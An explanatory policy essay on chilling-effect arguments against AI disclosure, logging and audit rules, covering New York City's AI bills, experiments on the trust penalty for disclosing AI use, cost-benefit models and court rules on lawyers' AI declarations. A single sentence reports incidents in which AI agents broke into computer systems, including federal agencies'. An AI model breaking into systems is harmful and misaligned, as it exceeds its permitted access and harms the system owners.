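# Chilling-effect arguments against AI oversight rules and how policymakers weigh them

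## What is a chilling-effect argument against an AI rule?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful, beneficial activity because they fear the consequences of a rule that does not forbid it. The idea comes from American free-speech law, and opponents of AI rules use it to argue that a rule aimed at bad uses will also frighten people away from good ones. They make this argument even against oversight rules, which leave the use of AI legal and only require someone to disclose it, keep records of it or submit to an audit.

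In a recent example, all 51 members of the New York City Council sat as one committee on 5 October 2026 to hear evidence on Speaker Julie Menin's package of AI bills. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bills would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation and have a kill switch, reward whistleblowers, and let residents sue when a jailbroken tool (one that someone has tricked into ignoring its safeguards) harms them. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), the hearing followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of federal agencies.

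In testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, Tomkowitz (2026) opposed much of the package and warned that it could "inhibit AI adoption by businesses seeking to serve New Yorkers". He argued that the bills define terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they might cover routine office software, and that some bills require compliance with standards that nobody has written yet. A business that fails to comply could face civil penalties, private lawsuits, whistleblowers seeking bounties and possibly criminal charges.

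Tomkowitz argues that a rule meant for dangerous systems makes the owner of a harmless one nervous, which is a chilling-effect argument, though he never uses the term. His evidence is thin. He cites the Chamber's own report for the claim that most small businesses in New York worry about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws, but that doesn't show they would drop a tool over it, and he names no business that has. *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), from the New York startup news site AlleyWatch, argues more narrowly that a city permit system for every AI tool would hurt startups most.

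### Where the idea comes from

American judges developed the chilling-effect doctrine in McCarthy-era cases about laws against suspected communists, according to *Chilling Effect*, a reference article from Middle Tennessee State University. An early source is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952). Oklahoma had required all state employees to swear that they did not belong, and in the past five years had not belonged, to any organisation on the federal Attorney General's list of subversive groups. Some staff of a state college did not take the oath, and a taxpayer sued to stop their pay. The Court struck down the oath because it treated people who had joined a listed group without knowing its aims the same as those who knew them.

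Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed, and added that the oath would also affect people who were not in court. He wrote that it had "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit" which teachers should cultivate, and that it would make future teachers timid about what they joined. Oklahoma had not forbidden anyone to join a harmless club, but a cautious teacher could still conclude that it was safest to join nothing.

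The phrase "chilling effect" appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965). In October 1963, Louisiana police arrested the director of a civil rights organisation and two of its associates under the state's anti-communist laws, raided their offices and took the membership lists. A state judge threw out the warrants and another ruling suppressed the seized evidence, but officials kept threatening to prosecute. The organisation said these actions had scared away members and donors, and were meant to.

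Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the prosecution itself caused the harm, whether or not it succeeded. An acquittal two years later does not undo the loss of donors who have already stopped giving. The Court therefore let people challenge an overbroad speech law before any trial, without first showing that the state could not lawfully regulate their own conduct. Otherwise, he wrote, only "those hardy enough to risk criminal prosecution" would find out where the limits lay.

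These were remarks in particular cases until Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, built a theory out of them. Penalties are meant to deter people, so deterrence is an objection to a law only when it reaches conduct that the law protects. Schauer traced the cause to the "possibility of error and the consequent uncertainty" in any legal system. Courts misread statutes and get facts wrong. A speaker who knows this stays well clear of the legal limit, and so leaves some lawful things unsaid. Youn (2013), drawing on Schauer, describes the effect as government action indirectly deterring a speaker from exercising a right.

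The Supreme Court has since given a fuller list of causes in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threats. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, quotes the passage, by Justice Elena Kagan, at length. A speaker may be unsure whether her speech is legal, believe it is legal but fear that a court will get it wrong, or expect to win but fear the legal costs. Tomkowitz's complaints fit this list fairly well, because broad definitions and unwritten standards leave a business unsure whether it is complying, and private lawsuits make it expensive to defend itself even when it is.

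Free-speech law also recognises that fear of exposure can chill speech, even without a legal penalty. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because members could suffer if their names came out. That case is closer to the AI debate than *Dombrowski* is, because Alabama demanded disclosure.

### Duties to disclose, to keep records and to be audited

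A disclosure duty requires someone to tell a court, patient, customer, regulator or the public about the use of AI, or about how a developer built a system. In October 2026, New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration proposed one for customer service. According to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026), businesses would have to disclose when they use an automated chatbot and give customers the option of a human. Someone disputing a phone bill, for example, would be told if they were talking to a chatbot.

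A logging duty requires someone to keep records of what people asked an AI system and what it did. For example, a phone company might have to store its chatbot's conversations with customers for two years so that an inspector could check what the chatbot had promised. A New York City bill from Councilman Frank Morano comes close to a logging duty. It would make chatbot providers give users access to their own chat logs, according to TALKERS magazine's *NYC Councilman Morano Pushing Chatbot Privacy Bill* (2026), but that is different from requiring providers to keep logs. The bill would also restrict the use of stored conversations for advertising. Morano presents it as a privacy measure, and privacy is also a common worry about proposals to keep more records.

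An audit duty requires someone to let an independent party examine a system or a developer's practices. New York City has had such a law, Local Law 144, since 2021. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the nation. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring decisions must obtain an independent bias audit within a year of using the tool. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates about the tool, so the law combines an audit with disclosure. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, according to Hoodline (2026).

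All of these differ from a ban, and from a licence, under which nobody may sell or use a product until someone else approves it. The distinction can be hard to draw. Introduction 2602, the bill Tomkowitz attacks most directly, would require third-party validation before a company may market, sell or deploy an AI system, and he objects that this could work as an approval system. If he is right about the drafting, 2602 is closer to a licence than to an audit duty. The rule itself would keep a harmless product off the market until it was validated, even if the company was not afraid to release it. Tomkowitz's proposed substitute, risk assessment and documentation for clearly defined high-risk uses, would be an ordinary oversight rule.

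### Four effects that people confuse

Suppose a lawyer writes a brief herself and asks a chatbot to tighten one paragraph. She reads the new version, prefers it and files the brief with it. Her court then begins requiring every filing to state whether its author used AI, as some American courts have done and the federal Fifth Circuit considered doing. The rule permits what she did, but it may still change her behaviour.

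Suppose the lawyer stops using the chatbot because she worries that the judge will read the declaration as an admission of carelessness, or that opposing counsel will use it against her. The paragraph stays wordy, or her client pays for another half hour of editing. This chilling effect makes nobody safer, because the use was harmless.

Now suppose the same lawyer would have let the chatbot write the whole argument and filed it without checking that the cases exist. If the prospect of signing a declaration stops her, that is intended deterrence, the drop in harmful or careless activity that a rule is meant to cause. A fall in AI use will usually include both chilling and intended deterrence. Suppose lawyers in one district used chatbots on a thousand filings a month before the rule and six hundred after it. The four hundred filings no longer involving a chatbot could have been unread drafts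 full of invented cases, filings in which it only tightened paragraphs, or any mixture, and the total alone doesn't show which.

The lawyer may also keep using the chatbot and fill in the form. She then bears a compliance cost, the time and money spent obeying a rule, whether or not she gives anything up. Ten minutes a filing adds up across a profession, but she still gets her paragraph edited. The distinction is less clear if the chatbot saves her five minutes and the declaration takes ten, because she will stop using it without being afraid of anything. A useful practice disappears, as it does with a chill, but the remedy is different. A shorter form would bring her back, while a frightened lawyer would want to know what happens to her after she signs.

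Or she keeps using the chatbot and leaves the declaration out. This concealment is easy to mistake for a chilling effect, because the court's files look the same as if she had stopped using it. If a hundred lawyers used chatbots before the rule and ten declare it afterwards, the other ninety may have stopped or may still be using them without declaring it. Local Law 144 has a similar problem. In an audit, the state comptroller pressed the city to investigate more actively and catch employers that do not report themselves, Hoodline notes, so a low number of declared hiring tools is poor evidence that employers have abandoned them.

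Distinguishing a chill from concealment matters because they call for different responses. A chill is a reason to narrow or clarify the rule, while concealment seems at first to be a reason to enforce it. But concealment may also be a sign of a chill. Lawyers who would rather break a rule than admit to using a chatbot must strongly fear the admission, and some of their more scrupulous colleagues have probably stopped using chatbots.

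Tomkowitz's testimony shows how easily these effects are confused. In consecutive sentences he predicts "significant compliance burdens" and lower adoption, without saying how much of either he expects. A café owner who loses an afternoon to paperwork but keeps her booking assistant has borne a compliance burden. If she gets rid of a harmless assistant because she fears a lawsuit, the rule has had a chilling effect. Adoption would also fall if a vendor withdrew a tool because it leaks customers' data, but the Council would presumably welcome that.

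### What changes when the argument moves to technology

In free-speech law, a chilling effect can be enough for a court to strike down a statute. According to *Chill*, courts have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law because it might chill some other protected behaviour. *Chill* argues that speech is unusual because it benefits listeners and a society trying to govern itself, as well as speakers. Constitutional lawyers do not usually talk about gun ownership or abortion as goods the public should want more of, even where they defend the individual's right. Youn likewise confines her analysis to First Amendment rights, because her argument rests on values specific to free speech.

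The lawyer's lost edit is an economic and practical loss, and it may be a large one if thousands of lawyers each lose half an hour a week. But it has no constitutional priority of its own over the judge's wish to know how a brief was produced. A legislature can weigh it like any other loss, against the invented citations the rule prevents and whatever the court gains from knowing.

This also affects how much proof to ask for. In cases about forced disclosure, the Supreme Court has often judged a chill likely without evidence that anyone had fallen silent. That leniency is arguably justified when political association is at risk, but the same justification doesn't apply to a chilling-effect argument about booking software.

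Defenders of the argument reply that AI use can benefit people other than the user, much as speech benefits listeners. A lawyer who works faster may charge less, for example, and Tomkowitz points to productivity and better public services. This is a fair point, so the loss from a chill may be bigger than what the deterred user gives up. But someone still has to estimate that loss case by case, and it may be very different for a tool that tightens paragraphs than for one that catches errors in prescriptions. Some AI rules do affect speech directly, for instance by forcing a company to publish a statement it would rather not make, and the constitutional tests apply to those rules in their own right.

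A rule about a technology may not reduce its use overall. Menin told Gioino that rules of this kind "actually improve people's faith in these AI technologies". If she is right, more people may use AI lawfully with the rule than without it. Her claim is a forecast, as is the Chamber's, and both could come true. For example, a nervous bakery owner might take down the shop's chatbot while the shop's customers become more willing to trust their bank's chatbot.

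## How could a duty to disclose, record or be audited deter harmless uses?

A rule can leave AI legal and still make it not worth using. Suppose a person uses an AI tool only when the benefit to her exceeds the compliance cost, the expected disclosure penalty and the expected legal exposure added together. In symbols, she uses it when

B > C + D + L

The disclosure penalty is the trust or esteem she loses for the same work once other people know AI helped with it. D is that loss multiplied by the chance that anyone finds out. L is the chance that the use, or the paperwork about it, leads to a lawsuit or an investigation, multiplied by the harm that would do her.

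For example, a lawyer might save $40 of time by asking a chatbot to tighten one paragraph. Filling in her court's AI declaration would cost her $10. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the judge will think less of her, which would hurt her as much as losing $200, so D is $20. She also expects a 1% chance of a dispute over the declaration that would cost her $1,500, so L is $15. The total of $45 exceeds the $40 she would save, so she edits the paragraph herself, although no single one of these costs would have stopped her.

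A disclosure duty deters harmless uses mainly by turning a small chance of discovery into a near certainty. It also adds legal risk, since a user can get into trouble for a mistaken declaration even when the use was harmless. A logging duty mainly adds compliance costs and legal risk, because someone has to pay for storage and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand records that would not otherwise exist. An audit duty usually adds the most to compliance costs, because auditors charge fees and staff have to answer their questions. It also makes discovery more likely if the company must publish the results, as employers in New York City must do with their bias audits.

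When a rule's definitions are vague, people spend time working out whether it covers them, declare trivial uses to be safe, and still risk guessing wrong. Researchers, editors and reviewers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) were unsure which uses of AI they should declare in academic papers. Asking other people may not help much, because readers and writers can have different standards. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study in which 727 people judged short scenarios, readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. A writer who relies on her own judgment will probably disclose less than her readers expect.

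A rule that adds the same cost to every use can deter harmless uses while allowing harmful ones, because users weigh the cost only against their own benefit. A lawyer who carelessly lets a chatbot write an entire brief may save a whole day, while one who uses it to tighten a paragraph saves a few minutes. Adding $45 to the cost of each use would deter the harmless edit but not the careless brief. To deter the careless lawyer, the rule has to burden her more than the careful one, for instance by requiring a signed statement that she checked her citations.

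### How large is the disclosure penalty?

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published the best-known experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust in people who disclosed using AI was lower than trust in people who did not, by 16% for grading, 18% for advertising and 20% for design.

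In a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) looked for the reasons by asking 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns, and some complained that she was "taking the easy route" or not paying attention herself. Some of these concerns are a sensible reaction to a risky way of choosing staff. The loss of trust that follows disclosure is therefore partly intended deterrence, and it has a chilling effect when it also discourages harmless uses.

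The evidence is mixed on whether a general duty to disclose would remove the stigma by ensuring that nobody stands out for complying. The penalty persisted whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a newsletter from the journal that published the 13 experiments. But telling a participant that one person had to disclose does not recreate a workplace where everyone does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which readers penalised AI-written text when they believed they were reading a mix of AI and human writing. If the penalty depends on that mix, a rule that everyone obeyed might shrink it over time.

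Colleagues also judge AI users harshly. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did rate them that way. The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), gives more detail on three experiments. In one, 497 people predicted how others would see them if they used either an "AI" tool or a "dashboard" tool, and they expected to look lazier with the AI. In another, 1,203 people rated employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users lowest for competence and diligence. In the third, 1,746 people did a hiring task with money at stake, and those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates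 who did.

People can be penalized for using AI even when their work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers the same code with different accounts of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and marked down women and older workers more.

How harshly people judge AI use varies a lot with the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people thought worse of someone who used AI for personal messages, even if the user was honest about it, but criticised practical uses such as organising schedules far less. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that the penalty for using AI in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment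 shrank when AI was useful for the job.

Disclosure can even increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment in which a statement about AI use in research abstracts did so by settling readers' suspicions. In advertising, studies have found effects in both directions, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), which reviews experiments with American, Dutch and British samples. The penalty may also fade, since *Inspired or entitled?* suggests that knowing who uses AI tools tells colleagues less as the tools become standard at work. Policymakers therefore shouldn't apply a figure from one profession in 2025 to every use of AI.

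### Do people give up AI when others can see them using it?

Most of these experiments measured what observers thought of AI users, who might expect to lose a little esteem and still use AI. Almog (2026) measured use itself in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories such as "bear" and "truck". For each of 50 pictures, a worker chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

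A human resources specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only how many answers each worker got right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist was looking for the workers who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

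In Almog's theory, D becomes a gap in confidence. A worker who cares only about accuracy should take the AI's advice whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than her own answer. If she expects the specialist to rate her lower for switching, she will take the advice only when that gap is larger. Suppose she would give up ten points of accuracy to avoid being seen to switch, and the AI is right 85% of the time. She will now reject its advice when she is between 75% and 85% sure of her own answer, although following it would make her more accurate.

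Workers who knew that the specialist could see their reliance on the AI switched to its answer about 14% less often than workers whose reliance was private (on 26.2% of pictures, compared with 30.5%). Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better.

In Almog's theory, workers should reject the advice that was least useful to them, which was the advice on close calls. Those whose reliance was visible seem to have been less selective, turning down advice that was about as useful as the advice they took. Almog simulated randomly overriding 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private. This cut their accuracy gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

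The workers had reason to worry. When Almog asked returning workers to score one another for money, they penalised three extra uses of the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good records made no difference.

This is the best evidence here that visibility can deter a useful practice, but it doesn't involve a legal rule. The workers were labelling pictures for a stranger, and they could not hide their use of the AI, as people under a real disclosure duty often can. Almog argues, however, that the effect may be larger in ordinary jobs, where employees are less sure what their managers are looking for.

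### How can required records become evidence in a lawsuit?

For companies, L may matter more than embarrassment, and reporting requirements could increase it. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, argue that every report an AI law requires gives plaintiffs something to compare with what the company tells investors and customers. If the two differ, the company may face a claim under the AI law and another for fraud or misleading consumers.

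Their main example involves a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, that struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required the company to report what had happened, but the full account became public only after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough to support allegations that the company had knowingly made false statements.

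The court let investors sue over Cruise's use of "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines the term, but not over "fully driverless", which to a reasonable listener meant that no safety driver sat in the car. Pao and colleagues expect AI laws to cause similar problems, since states define their terms differently and set different deadlines. For example, New York will give developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

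The Cruise case is a poor example of a chilling effect, though, because the company got into trouble for leaving the dragging out of its public account, and reporting duties are meant to deter such omissions. The worry is more convincing for an honest company that uses a technical term loosely, or whose chief executive says "all our systems" when a report covers only one. Even that company may keep using AI and change only what it says about it. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public and to be wary of words like "all" and "fully". If companies follow that advice, the public may hear fewer specific claims about safety, including true ones.

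L is also hard to estimate. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, which is one more than in 2024 (a 7% rise) and 129% more than in 2023. The count covers AI-related suits in general, so it doesn't show how many relied on records that an AI law required.

### What do people do instead of giving up AI?

Some people hide their AI use. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*. Whether hiding is worth the risk therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If, for example, disclosure would reduce trust in someone by 20 points and exposure would reduce it by 50, hiding has the smaller expected loss when the chance of exposure is below 40%. Any fine for hiding lowers that threshold.

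For much writing, the chance of being caught hiding AI use is low. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* described academic disclosure as an "honour" system, in which an author could write "used to improve grammar" to mask much heavier use. Stigma can tempt people to do this. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one person said they would have to be careful about disclosing AI use: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

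When AI use is easy to hide, the penalty falls mostly on people who obey the rule, as Schilke and Reimann warn. It can even fall on people who don't use AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in Britain could pay to destroy the earnings of strangers who had counted emojis in a grid, some with AI help. The strangers all had perfect scores, and the players gained nothing by destroying the strangers' money. On average, players destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had used AI for every task. Not all of that is a penalty for using AI, since some people in games of this kind destroy money for no clear reason.

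Niszczota and Grützner also compared AI use that the players could observe with use that the strangers reported themselves. Players gave harsher punishments to people who only said they had not used AI than to people they knew had not used it. But they punished heavy users less when those users reported their own use. So a lawyer who stops using chatbots and truthfully declares "no AI" may still lose some trust, which weakens the case for giving up chatbots.

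A cautious person may instead disclose too much. This protects her legally, but a detailed statement can reduce trust more than a short one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust declined only with the detailed version. Readers checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, which a rule's supporters presumably want. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a short standard form with details on request would do less harm than a rule so vague that people declare everything.

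People who can choose where they work or publish may move to avoid these duties. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reports that Meta and YouTube require creators to label some AI-generated content, while X, Reddit and Bluesky have no such general requirement. A video that moves from YouTube to X is still public, so counting it as chilled would exaggerate the loss. But its viewers no longer get a label, so the rule loses some of its benefit.

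Wu and colleagues modeled a platform that requires labels on AI content and catches and punishes some creators who omit them. Creators choose whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. They assume that viewers think less of content with an AI label. In the model, the platform does best with mandatory disclosure only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. When AI is poor, the rule mainly discourages its use without improving what viewers see. When AI is very good, the rule can suppress high-quality work. Creators as a group lose from disclosure even when the platform gains. This follows from the assumption about viewers, so it would matter less if they stopped marking down labeled content.

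Finally, people may keep using AI but take more care. Some participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* thought that writing a disclosure could help authors reflect on how they had used AI. This would be the best outcome for a rule, because the lawyer who used to file unread drafts would still save time but would also check the citations. But taking more time does not always improve the work. The workers in Almog's study spent longer on their first answers without improving them.

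### How large would a chill have to be to outweigh the benefits?

Suppose the members of a profession use AI 1,000 times. Of these uses, 950 are sound and produce 100 units of benefit each, and 50 are careless and do 1,000 units of harm each. A disclosure rule prevents 30% of the careless uses, deters 10% of the sound ones and imposes a burden of 2 units on each use that remains.

The rule prevents 15 careless uses, which saves 15,000. It deters 95 sound uses, which loses 9,500. The other 890 uses now cost 2 each in paperwork, or 1,780 altogether. The net gain is

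15,000 − 9,500 − 1,780 = 3,720

The rule is therefore worth having, even though it has a real chilling effect. It would do more harm than good only if it deterred more than about 14% of sound uses, or 133 of them. Deciding whether to adopt a rule requires estimating the size of its chilling effect, not just showing that one exists.

The break-even point also depends on how well the rule works. If the rule prevented only 15% of the careless uses, it would break even when it deterred about 6% of the sound ones. If the people responsible for the 15 careless uses instead checked their work and kept using AI, each of those uses would become worth 100, and the net gain after subtracting paperwork would rise to 5,190.

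The workers in Almog's study cut their reliance on AI by about 14%, which matches the break-even point, but the comparison makes the rule look better than it should. In the example, the rule stops careless uses three times as often as sound ones, whereas the workers became no more selective. If a rule cut both kinds of use by 14%, it would save 7,000, lose 13,300 and add 1,720 in paperwork, for a net loss of 8,020. With these numbers, any rule that deters both kinds equally produces a net loss, because the sound uses are worth 95,000 and the careless ones cost 50,000. The rule has to deter careless use at nearly twice the rate of sound use just to make up for the sound uses lost, before counting paperwork.

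When a rule is clear, careless users have more to fear from an inspector who checks their work than careful users do. Colleagues who think less of anyone who uses AI judge both groups alike, which favours rules that deter through inspection over rules that deter through colleagues' disapproval.

### Could audits be worthwhile even if they scare some companies away?

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give a theoretical argument for audits. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer who would find it costly to switch. The vendor supplies only as much documentation as the customer requires. It also spends too little on reducing harm, because outsiders would struggle to prove that the system caused any. Independent audits make such proof more likely, so the vendor spends more on safety. In the model, stronger audits always raise welfare until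 the vendor does as much to prevent harm as society would want.

In their worked example, expected harm is 0.37 on a scale where 1 is certain harm. It falls to 0.27 if customers can switch vendors more easily, and to zero if there are also strong independent audits.

Burnat and Davidson get this result by assuming that the customer adopts the system whatever the audit rule. They also ignore the cost of running the audits and treat fines as transfers with no loss to society. Their model has one vendor and one period, everyone in it knows how risky the system is, and the numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. They acknowledge that an audit done only for show would achieve little.

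In the appendix, the vendor stays in the market only if its benefit from selling the system exceeds its costs and expected penalties. With the numbers from the worked example, the vendor needs a benefit of about 0.12 without audits and 0.20 with audits strong enough to eliminate the harm. A vendor with a benefit of 0.15 would therefore sell the system if there were no audits, but withdraw it under audits that strong.

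With such withdrawals, whether audits benefit society depends on how many systems disappear. Suppose many vendors sell systems like this one, each worth 1 to society before subtracting harm and other costs, and nobody replaces a system that disappears. Strong audits raise the net value of each remaining system from about 0.58 to 0.80, so society still gains unless more than about 27% of the systems disappear. If that starting value is only 0.5, nearly three-quarters of the systems could disappear before society was worse off.

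## Why have some courts refused to make lawyers declare AI use?

American judges began writing rules about AI in 2023, after two New York lawyers were found to have filed a ChatGPT-generated brief that cited nonexistent cases. By June 2024, Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* had counted 28 standing orders (rules a judge sets for his or her own cases) on AI, from about 2% of more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges. Most of the orders let people use AI if they disclosed which content it had produced and certified that the content was accurate.

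In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule for everyone who files there. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces new text) or that a human had checked any text it produced. When the court invited comments, more than a dozen attorneys and a Texas federal judge objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). Some warned that the rule could discourage lawyers from using AI in beneficial ways. Other lawyers wanted a stricter rule, Law360 reported.

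### The careful lawyer and the careless one

The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that regularly argues cases before the Fifth Circuit, made the fullest version of the chilling-effect argument in its *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024). Its lawyers Paul Sherman and Ari Bargil compare two practitioners. One asks ChatGPT to draft an entire motion to dismiss an employment case. The other writes his own motion, then pastes a clumsy section into ChatGPT and asks for a clearer, shorter version with the same meaning. They argue that most judges would think the first lawyer reckless but would be glad to read the second lawyer's improved prose.

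The proposed rule would have required the same declaration from both lawyers. The careful one might therefore fear that the judges would confuse him with the careless one and read his brief more sceptically. He could stop using ChatGPT, which would help neither his client nor the court, or he could falsely certify that he had not used it, knowing that this kind of editing is "essentially impossible to detect". Neither response would prevent invented citations.

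Sherman and Bargil also thought that many lawyers could not comply even if they wanted to. Westlaw, a legal research service, had just added a feature that answers legal questions with AI-written text. One lawyer might copy some of that text into a research memo, and a colleague might then use it in a brief without knowing where it came from. The definition of generative AI was another problem. Both men used BriefCatch, an editing tool that suggests plainer wording, and its maker was planning to add AI. If a future version suggested replacing "notwithstanding the fact that" with "even though", it was unclear whether a lawyer who accepted the change would have to declare it. They predicted that some lawyers would avoid such tools to be safe, some would fail to declare by accident, and some would declare everything, which would give the court no useful information.

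They asked the court to reject the rule or, failing that, to adopt a narrower certificate. Every filer would state that *if* anyone had used generative AI in drafting, a human had reviewed and approved all the resulting text. Lawyers would sign the same statement whether or not they had used AI, so it wouldn't reveal who had. That would remove most of the disclosure penalty while still requiring filers to certify human review. It would also solve much of the problem with the research memo, because a lawyer who checks every citation in her brief could sign without tracing the origin of each paragraph.

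Under the narrower, conditional certificate, judges and opposing lawyers are not told when AI wrote part of a brief, so they don't know to check its citations more closely. Sherman and Bargil do not discuss this drawback. How much it matters depends on whether people would have honestly disclosed their AI use under the broader rule.

The comment is weak evidence of a chill. Its two lawyers are hypothetical, and Sherman and Bargil name nobody who had given up a useful tool, although some judges' standing orders had been in force for months by then. The argument is better as a criticism of the rule's design. Sherman and Bargil show that a declaration of AI use poorly separates risky filings from safe ones, and they offer a less burdensome way to get most of the benefit.

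### What the Fifth Circuit decided

The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in June 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court declined to adopt a special rule "at this time", reminded filers that existing rules already require them to check filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse conduct that otherwise deserved a sanction.

The reason the Fifth Circuit judges gave matches one of the Institute for Justice's objections, that the rule was redundant. Sherman and Bargil had pointed out that federal courts can already punish lawyers for arguments with no basis in law, for frivolous appeals and for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar. The judges did not mention the worry that the rule would discourage lawyers from using AI, though they had read the comments and it may have influenced some of them. Opponents of disclosure duties can fairly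 cite the decision for the view that courts don't need them, but not as a finding that such duties scare lawyers away from AI.

A chilling effect does matter more when a rule is redundant, though, because the rule's small added protection does little to offset the loss of any useful work it deters.

Scholars who welcomed the decision gave Law360 a similar mix of reasons. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, said that existing rules and sanctions were enough. Maura Grossman, a law professor, complained that some judges only issued warnings while others required lawyers to preserve all their prompts or banned AI outright. These differences make litigation more expensive and mistakes more likely for anyone who practises in several courts, so her objection is mainly about compliance costs. Only Daniel Linna of Northwestern University predicted a "chilling effect" in those words, and he was thinking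 partly of tools that legal aid organisations have built and vetted for people who cannot afford lawyers. Judges who had issued orders, by contrast, told Law360 that an order could teach lawyers and unrepresented litigants about the risks of AI.

### Courts that require a declaration

In September 2024, three months after the Fifth Circuit decided not to require disclosure of AI use, a trial court in its territory began requiring it. Under the local rules of the Northern District of Texas, any brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page under a separate heading, and the judge may order the party to identify the parts involved. A lawyer in Dallas must therefore declare her AI use to the trial judge, but not to the Fifth Circuit on appeal. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a consultation paper from England and Wales, quotes the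 Texas rule alongside others.

Some judges want much more detail. In May 2025, José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, ordered anyone using generative AI to disclose it, identify exactly which portions it generated, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they verified every citation. A lawyer who used AI to tighten one paragraph would spend more time complying with this order than the tool had saved her.

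In New South Wales, the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23 sets different rules for evidence and argument. An affidavit or witness statement must state that its author did not use AI to generate the content. A lawyer who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. According to the Civil Justice Council, these requirements appear to force lawyers to reveal AI use in argument as well.

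Judge Nina Wang of the federal trial court in Colorado has one of the broadest disclosure orders. Her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in effect since December 2025, requires every filing to include a certificate, signed by everyone who helped draft it, stating whether they used generative AI. If they did, they must also certify that a human checked the AI's language for accuracy, including any that was later edited, and that the citations are real. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party can refile it. She had already had trouble with AI in a case involving the company My Pillow. When she asked a lawyer in that case whether generative AI had produced his motion, he answered "Not initially," according to a July 2025 order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2025).

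Requiring a certificate from everyone takes non-users a little time, but it has an advantage over the Texas rule. There, a brief with no disclosure could come from a lawyer who did not use AI, had never heard of the rule or was hiding their use. In Wang's court, a lawyer who doesn't know the rule will leave out the certificate and learn of it when the judge strikes the filing. A lawyer who wants to hide AI use has to sign a false statement, which is riskier than omitting a disclosure.

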